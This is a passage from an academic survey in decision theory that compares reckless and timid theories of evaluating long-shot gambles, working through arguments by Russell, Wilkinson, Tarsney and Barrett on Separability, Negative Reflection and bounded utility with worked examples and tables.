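Wilkinson's complaint relies on a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection. Under this principle, if one option is not better than another whatever the answer to a question turns out to be, then it is not better before the answer is known. Russell shows that Negative Reflection is inconsistent with recklessness, given stochastic dominance.

The proof adapts the puzzle about two independent copies of the generalised St Petersburg gamble. Let the first copy, *X*, have payoffs of 3, 13, 105 and so on, and shift each payoff of the second copy, *Y*, one step along the series, to 13, 105, 1,681 and so on. *Y* dominates *X*, so *Y* is better. But recklessness makes *X* better than any single payoff in the series, including whatever *Y* turns out to pay. So *Y* is not better than *X* given any particular outcome of *Y*. By Negative Reflection, *Y* is then not better than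 *X* before its outcome is known, which is a contradiction.

The Indology objection therefore does not support recklessness. Its premises imply recklessness, but two of them, dominance and Negative Reflection, also imply that recklessness is false, so the premises cannot all be true. A reckless agent violates the same principle as an agent who uses tail discounting.

A defender of recklessness could weaken the principle by applying it only to questions with finitely many possible answers. This blocks Russell's proof, but it also blocks the Indology objection. If the background has only finitely many possible values, one of them is the worst, and the gamble then cannot dominate.

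A more promising option is to apply Negative Reflection only when both options have finite expected value. Expected value theory satisfies this version, and tail discounting still violates it, because a Laplace background has a finite expectation. But it is hard to see why the principle should be restricted this way. The idea that we should not prefer something when every discovery would remove the preference has nothing to do with finite expectations. The restricted principle might also apply to none of our actual choices. If the density of the universe's volume is proportional to *V*^(−5/3), its expected volume is infinite, and total value has no well-defined expectation if average welfare might be positive or negative.

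Negative Reflection has another drawback, which Russell considers less serious. Suppose that a hike and a theatre show are incomparable, and that adding a sticker to either would not make it better than the other. Option *A* gives the show on heads and the hike on tails. Option *B* gives the hike and a sticker on heads and the show on tails. *B* dominates *A*, because it offers the same even chances of a hike and a show, plus a possible sticker. But *B* is not better than *A* given heads or given tails, so Negative Reflection implies that *B* is not better overall. Anyone who accepts both dominance and Negative Reflection must therefore deny that outcomes can be incomparable in this way.

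Positive Reflection avoids this problem. It requires that if one option is at least as good as another given every possible answer to a question, it is at least as good before the answer is known. Russell supports it with an argument about the value of information. Suppose an agent can take a gamble, leave it, or commit to learning how many people exist and then taking it only if that is at least as good as leaving it. This conditional plan should be at least as good as leaving the gamble, since it follows a better-informed judgement. But suppose Positive Reflection fails, so that taking the gamble is at least as good given every possible number of people and yet is not as good overall. The conditional plan then amounts to taking the gamble, so it is not as good as leaving it, despite using more information.

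Given dominance, Positive Reflection also rules out recklessness, by nearly the same proof. Together with other standard axioms, it leads to expected utility theory with bounded utility. So the kind of reasoning behind the Indology objection favours one timid theory, while still counting against tail discounting. I think this is the best argument for bounded utility in the debate over background uncertainty, although it doesn't make the loss of Background Independence less strange.

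### Small shifts in middling probabilities

Bounded utility is less effective against long shots than it first appears. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, which Tarsney published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2024, the argument begins with two choices. With illustrative numbers, they look like this:

| Choice | Option | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small probability (0.999 and 0.001) | Sure gain | 1 | 1 |
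| | Long shot | 0 | 2,000 |
| Small shift (0.4995 and 0.5005) | Sure gain | 2,001 | 1 |
| | Better odds | 0 | 2,000 |

In the small-shift choice, there is already a nearly even chance of 2,000 units. The agent can either add one unit to whatever happens or raise the probability of the 2,000 units from 0.4995 to 0.5005. As in the long-shot choice, the riskier option has an expected value one unit higher and depends on a probability difference of 0.001. Tarsney thinks that people who object to the long shot should object equally to giving up the sure unit for better odds, and that real choices usually involve small shifts. A voter, for instance, slightly raises a candidate's middling chance of winning.

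Someone who wants to resist small shifts in general needs a strong principle. For some improvement and some small probability *p*, making the improvement for sure must always be better than moving a probability of *p* or less from one outcome to another, however far apart the two outcomes are. Tarsney shows that this principle leads to cyclic preferences. An example uses three equally likely states and an unrealistically large *p* of 1/3. The numbers count how many times the improvement has occurred.

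| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*₀ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *P*₁ | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| *P*₂ | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| *P*₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step adds one improvement in every state and then takes away four in a single state, which has probability 1/3. The principle requires the agent to prefer each prospect to the one above it. But *P*₀ gives four improvements for sure and *P*₃ gives three, so *P*₀ is better than *P*₃ and the preferences form a cycle. A smaller *p* requires more states and more steps, but the result is the same. The only assumptions are that any outcome can get better, that a better outcome for sure beats a worse one for sure, and that preferences should not be cyclic. Tarsney allows that a cycle of 10¹⁵ steps would be hard to exploit, but still counts it as a serious problem.

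An agent who maximises expected utility has no cyclic preferences, so they must refuse at least one of the steps. If their utility is bounded, they can refuse a step even when the shift in probability is minute, because a sure improvement adds very little utility to an outcome near the upper bound. Suppose 100 billion people will live unless a disaster, with a probability of one in a billion, leaves nobody. One option adds a thousand lives whether or not the disaster happens, and the other removes the risk. The first adds ten times as many lives in expectation. But under the planner's utility function, *n*/(*n* + 1 million), removing the risk adds about 900 times as much expected utility. In this case, the bound makes the agent more willing to pursue a tiny shift in probability than someone who maximises expected value.

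Tail discounting does not resist all small shifts in probability either. An agent who ignores the most extreme outcomes still gives full value to reducing the risk of extinction from 0.5 to slightly below 0.5. Tarsney constructs another discounting theory that does resist all small shifts, by ignoring any advantage confined to a small enough range of a prospect's percentiles, but it produces the cyclic preferences just described.

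The preference gaps that Tarsney recommends avoid the cycle. An agent might begin with only one preference among the four prospects, for *P*₀ over *P*₃, and treat each choice as settling a further comparison. This agent can trade *P*₀ for *P*₁ and then *P*₁ for *P*₂. They then have to refuse *P*₃, because they now rank *P*₂ at least as high as *P*₀, which they prefer to *P*₃.

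## Can the near and the far be evaluated separately?

The galaxy argument and the Egyptology objection both rely on the idea that a choice should not depend on things it cannot affect. Separability is the most general form of this idea. It requires that, for any prospects *X*, *Y* and *A*, *X* is better than *Y* if and only if *X* + *A* is better than *Y* + *A*. Here *X* + *A* is the prospect that combines, in each state of the world, the outcome of *X* nearby with the outcome of *A* far away. The far-away prospect *A* can be certain or uncertain, and it can be correlated with *X* and *Y* in any way.

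### From Separability to recklessness

In the galaxy argument, *X* is clearly better than *Y* if we consider only our own galaxy. Separability implies that *X* is still better when we add the distant lives, but a timid theory has to deny this. If we reject timidity, a chain of trades like the devil's leads to recklessness.

Russell gives a shorter proof that doesn't use a chain. Suppose we can create one life for sure or take a 20 percent chance of creating six. There are five equally likely states, and the gamble would succeed in only one of them. A distant galaxy is empty in that state and contains between one and four lives in the others.

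| Lives | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure life | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the sure life | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total with the gamble | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The possible totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with the sure life, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with the gamble. The gamble's total stochastically dominates, so by Separability the gamble is better even without the distant galaxy. With a million states instead of five, the same construction shows that a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives is better than one life for sure. Separability and dominance therefore imply recklessness, and in these cases they require the same trade-off between probability and payoff as expected value theory.

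### Russell's contradiction

Russell also shows that Separability and dominance contradict each other if only the number of happy lives matters. The proof adapts a 2009 result by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane.

Let *W* be the St Petersburg gamble with lives as its prizes. *X* and *Y* each have the same probabilities as *W*, but every prize is one life smaller, so *W* dominates both. *X* and *Y* use the same tosses as *W*, plus one toss of a bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, *X* creates one life and *Y* creates one life fewer than twice the number *W* creates. If it lands tails, *X* and *Y* swap outcomes.

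| Bonus coin, first heads | H, 1 | H, 2 | H, 3 | … | T, 1 | T, 2 | T, 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | 2 | 4 | 8 | … | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
| *X* | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 3 | 7 | 15 | … |
| *Y* | 3 | 7 | 15 | … | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| *X* + *Y* | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| *W* + *W* | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

Since *W* is better than *X*, Separability implies that *W* + *W* is better than *X* + *W*. Since *W* is better than *Y*, Separability also implies that *X* + *W* is better than *X* + *Y*. So *W* + *W* is better than *X* + *Y*, even though the two have the same outcome in every state.

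The proof doesn't depend on whether a theory is timid or reckless, so defenders of both kinds of theory have to give up one of its premises. Seidenfeld and colleagues concluded that two prospects with the same probabilities of the same outcomes can differ in value. But then a gamble's value could depend on which tosses determine its outcome, for example whether it starts with the bonus coin or with the toss after it. Russell finds this untenable and keeps dominance.

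### Modest and dramatic violations

A similar example from Wilkinson makes the failure of Separability easier to see. *H* gives a St Petersburg gamble if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and *T* does the reverse. The two gambles are equally good. Now suppose the number of lives in a distant galaxy always equals the payoff of *H*.

| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
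| Total with *H* | 0 | 4 | 8 | … |
| Total with *T* | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |

Choosing *H* doubles the bet on heads, while choosing *T* hedges it. The total with *T* dominates the total with *H*, so the distant galaxy breaks the tie between them.

Russell concludes that we should not trust our strong intuitions about Separability, and should be much less confident in particular judgements such as the one about the galaxy. If dominance is true, what is better sometimes depends on distant events. Beckstead and Thomas anticipate something like this when they object only to dramatic violations of Separability. Russell is unsure what the distinction between dramatic and modest violations amounts to.

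Wilkinson's example suggests one way to draw the distinction. If *H* also guaranteed two extra lives, its totals would be 2, 6, 10 and so on, and would dominate those of *T*. So two lives are enough to outweigh the effect of the distant galaxy. In the galaxy argument, by contrast, no number of extra lives would make *X* better on a timid theory. This gives Beckstead and Thomas a reasonable basis for treating the cases differently, but they can no longer appeal to a general rule that unaffected lives are irrelevant to support their judgement about the galaxy.

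They could instead appeal to Simple Separability, which restricts the principle to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. It is consistent with dominance and strong enough for both proofs of recklessness. However, Russell doubts that anything supports it without also supporting the unrestricted principle. Wilkinson adds that it would rarely apply in practice, because even if we knew that the value of ancient Egypt lay between 0 and 1,000, that value could still be any of infinitely many numbers.

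Separability could instead apply to all prospects with finite expected value. This version covers the Egyptian case, and expected value theory satisfies it, but it has the same drawbacks as the corresponding restriction of Negative Reflection.

### The timid theories that remain

Russell's contradiction requires only Compensation, which is weaker than assuming that only lives matter. Under Compensation, any combination of good outcomes nearby and far away is just as good as some far outcome with nothing of value nearby, and as some nearby outcome with nothing of value far away. Separability can therefore survive if Compensation fails, for example because a galaxy can become so full of value that no improvement there could make up for a large loss elsewhere.

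Russell models this idea by giving near and far value separate bounded utility functions and adding them. Suppose *n* million lives in either galaxy have utility *n*/(*n* + 1). However outcomes in the two galaxies are correlated, the distant galaxy adds the same expected utility to both options, so it cannot affect their ranking. In the two-billion case from the galaxy argument, *X* now has the higher expected utility, as it should.

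The drawback is that location matters. One million lives in our galaxy and one million in the distant one have a combined utility of 1. If our galaxy is empty, the total is below 1 however many people live in the distant one. So it is better to have two million people divided equally between the galaxies than 10⁸⁰ people in the distant one alone.

The original problem also recurs within each galaxy in this model. If the two billion unaffected lives are on another planet in our own galaxy, they share a utility function with the lives we can create, and *Y* is again better. Dividing the universe into smaller regions would help only to a limited extent. If every region has the same upper limit on utility and there can be any number of regions, total utility is unbounded and the theory is reckless.

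A second theory applies one bounded utility function to the total value of near and far outcomes. It satisfies Compensation, because lives have the same value wherever they are. But if the function has both an upper and a lower bound, the theory violates Background Independence.

A third option is the function −2⁻ⁿ for *n* lives, which satisfies Background Independence but is bounded only if all lives are good. The function is risk-averse, so it ranks one good life for sure above even odds of none or two. Background Independence requires the same preference however many bad lives exist elsewhere, so each additional bad life must reduce utility by more than the last. The first bad life reduces utility by 1, the second by 2 and the third by 4. A one-in-a-million chance of twenty bad lives is then worse than one bad life for sure. Under expected value theory, the gamble would be worse only if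 it involved more than a million bad lives.

Russell proves a more general result that does not assume expected utility theory. It uses dominance, Background Independence, Compensation in both directions (so that enough bad can also offset any good) and two further principles:

- The Sure Thing Principle applies when two options are equally good if some event does not happen. Their overall ranking must then match their ranking if it does happen.
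- Simple Comparability requires that even odds of a good outcome and a bad one are better than, worse than or exactly as good as a neutral outcome.

Together these premises imply recklessness about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both, so a theory that is timid about both must reject at least one premise. Tail discounting rejects the Sure Thing Principle, because an improvement that matters conditional on an unlikely event may only break ties between prospects as a whole.

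| Theory | Separability | Background Independence | Compensation | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded near utility plus bounded far utility | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bounded utility of total value | No | No | Yes | No |
| −2⁻ⁿ, good lives only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| −2⁻ⁿ, good and bad lives | No | Yes | Yes | About bad lives |
| Tail discounting | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Compensation also causes trouble when the trade-offs are between people rather than places. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, imagine infinitely many hotel guests divided into a red team and a blue team. Each team has groups of rapidly increasing size, with 2 people in the first, 16 in the second and 512 in the third. In one game, a coin toss selects a team, and the coin is then tossed until it lands heads. Everyone in group *n* of the selected team gets a cake if that happens on toss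 *n*. In the other game, everyone in group *n* of both teams gets a cake if the first heads comes on toss *n* + 1, and nobody gets one if it comes on the first toss.

Each guest has the same chance of a cake in both games, so by Ex Ante Pareto the games are equally good. But the first game is certain to give out more cakes. If the first heads comes on toss 2, for example, the first game gives out 16 cakes and the second gives out 4. Hong and Russell prove a general version of this conflict from a weak principle that gains to some people can make up for losses to others. A theory that applies a bounded utility function to the number of cakes can accept that principle and prefer the first game, but it then violates Ex Ante Pareto, as it did in Alice's case.

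### Wilkinson's repaired argument

*Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson's 2024 reply to Russell in *Philosophical Studies*, restricts Separability to backgrounds that are probabilistically independent of both options. The restricted principle, Independent Separability, does not apply to the galaxy argument, which depends on correlation. But by Tarsney's dominance result, there are independent backgrounds against which a 1 percent chance of 200 units dominates one unit for sure. Independent Separability then implies that the gamble is also better with no background. The same reasoning works for any positive probability and a large enough prize, so recklessness follows.

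Russell's contradiction does not arise, because it requires gambles that depend on the same coins. In Wilkinson's example, the distant galaxy's value exactly matches the payoff of *H*. If the galaxy's value instead followed a separate St Petersburg gamble, the totals with *H* and with *T* would have the same probabilities and would still be equally good.

A simple ranking shows that Independent Separability, dominance and recklessness are consistent. Suppose one prospect counts as better than another whenever adding some independent background to both would make the first total dominate the second. Two prospects can never each be better than the other. If they could, adding both backgrounds to either prospect would produce a total that dominates itself, which is impossible.

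The repaired argument proves much more than recklessness, because Tarsney's result covers any two options with different finite expected values. Independent Separability therefore leads to every verdict of expected value theory except some of its claims that two options are equally good. Someone who would rather save ten lives for sure than take a 50% chance of saving 21 and otherwise save none has to reject Independent Separability, even if they have no objection to recklessness.

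The restricted principle implies that risk almost never matters in itself. Wilkinson notes that this rules out one tempting defence of the restriction, namely that a correlated background matters because it can turn a choice into a doubled bet or a hedge, as in the example of *H* and *T*. That defence assumes that risk does matter in itself.

Wilkinson's preferred defence is a weakened sure-thing principle. The full principle, applied to questions with infinitely many possible answers, rules out recklessness for nearly the same reason as Positive Reflection. The weaker version applies only if each answer leaves us with the same pair of options, shifted up or down by a constant. If one option is better in every such pair, it must be better overall.

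The weaker principle applies to an independent background, because learning the background's value shifts every outcome by the same amount. If the background is worth 50 units, the choice is between 51 for sure and a 1 percent chance of 250 with 50 otherwise. If it is worth 1,000, every outcome is 950 higher. The principle does not apply to two independent St Petersburg gambles, because learning that one paid 4 rather than 2 raises the value of that option and leaves the other unchanged. The weaker principle is therefore compatible with recklessness. Wilkinson's rationale is that the differences between outcomes matter more fundamentally than their absolute values, and a constant shift leaves those differences unchanged.

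### Where a defender of timidity can resist

A defender of bounded utility can accept the weakened sure-thing principle and deny that shifting both options by a constant leaves their ranking unchanged. This means denying Background Independence, which a bounded utility of total value already violates, so the repaired argument adds little to the existing case against that theory. The argument is a stronger objection to tail discounting, which satisfies Background Independence and has to reject the weakened principle itself because of its verdicts in the Indology case.

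Someone who gives near and far value separate bounded utilities can accept Independent Separability and dominance, but would reject Wilkinson's assumption that the value of the world is a single sum. Wilkinson supports this assumption with the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same number of people at each level of well-being. Separate utilities violate this principle, because moving people between galaxies changes the value of the outcome.

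The argument also depends on backgrounds with no worst possible value. If every life is good, the function −2⁻ⁿ satisfies Independent Separability and dominance without being reckless. Adding an independent background multiplies every option's expected utility by the same positive number, so the ranking never changes. But this reply works only if we can rule out arbitrarily large amounts of suffering, and it is hard to see how we could.

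*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) challenges the motivation for Independent Separability. The original idea was that distant, unaffected events are irrelevant, and this remains plausible even when they are correlated with our options. Such correlations may also be common, because the same facts about physics or human nature could affect both distant lives and the results of our choices. Barrett concludes that Independent Separability gives recklessness no real advantage over tail discounting.

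This objection weakens the principle's intuitive support but does not show that the principle is false. Wilkinson's argument needs only one independent background for each choice, and that background can be hypothetical. The weakened sure-thing principle also gives the restriction some support that does not depend on how often real backgrounds are independent.

Barrett prefers to require only that the ranking never depends on the actual baseline, meaning whatever would happen regardless of our choice. Suppose a charity is certain to save a thousand lives, while a research project has a one in 10¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. Tail discounting favours the charity if nothing else is at stake. But if there is already a 1 percent chance of 10²⁷ lives without the project, that outcome is no longer in the tail, and tail discounting favours the project. Barrett's alternative ignores tiny probabilities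 of *making* an enormous difference, so it favours the charity in both cases.

Like other theories about the difference an agent makes, this one violates stochastic dominance over whole outcomes. The changing baseline also creates a problem. In Barrett's example, an agent who ignores probabilities of 0.05 or less starts with a sure million dollars. They agree to reduce the chance of getting the million to 0.95 for a sure 50 dollars. The new prospect then becomes the baseline, so they accept another 50 dollars to reduce the chance to 0.9. Restoring the sure million would now raise its probability by 0.1, which is too much to ignore, so the agent would pay to return to where they started.

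### Leaving the options incomparable

The remaining premise of Russell's general result is Simple Comparability. Tarsney rejects it in *Exceeding Expectations*, which defends stochastic dominance as the only principle for ranking prospects. On this view, two prospects are incomparable if neither dominates the other. The preference gaps that Tarsney recommends in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* lead to a similar position, that rationality requires neither a preference for extreme long shots nor one against them.

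On the dominance-only view, one unit for sure and a 1 percent chance of 200 units are incomparable if we know the background. Adding a known amount to both cannot change this, so the view satisfies Background Independence. But enough independent uncertainty about the background makes the gamble better than the sure unit, so the view violates both Independent Separability and Negative Reflection.

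In the galaxy argument, *X* is better than *Y* if we ignore the distant lives. If we include them, neither total dominates, so the options become incomparable. Beckstead and Thomas would still object, since they think *X* is obviously better. But the background cannot make *Y* better, because *X* has the higher expected total, and a prospect with a lower finite expected value never dominates one with a higher expected value. This dependence on distant lives is milder than with bounded utility, which ranks *Y* above *X*.

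The view is less attractive when the background is known. Suppose tossing a fair coin creates a million good lives on heads and one slightly bad life on tails. Neither tossing the coin nor doing nothing dominates the other, so the view cannot rank the toss higher. Background uncertainty removes most of this problem. In this case, an independent Laplace background with a scale of 100,000 lives is wide enough to make tossing the coin better, and Tarsney thinks our actual uncertainty is far greater.

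For sufficiently extreme long shots, the options remain incomparable even with realistic uncertainty. Russell calls this a half-hearted rejection of recklessness, because taking the long shot is not worse than refusing it. It therefore doesn't support the judgement that the devil's last ticket is worse than the first.
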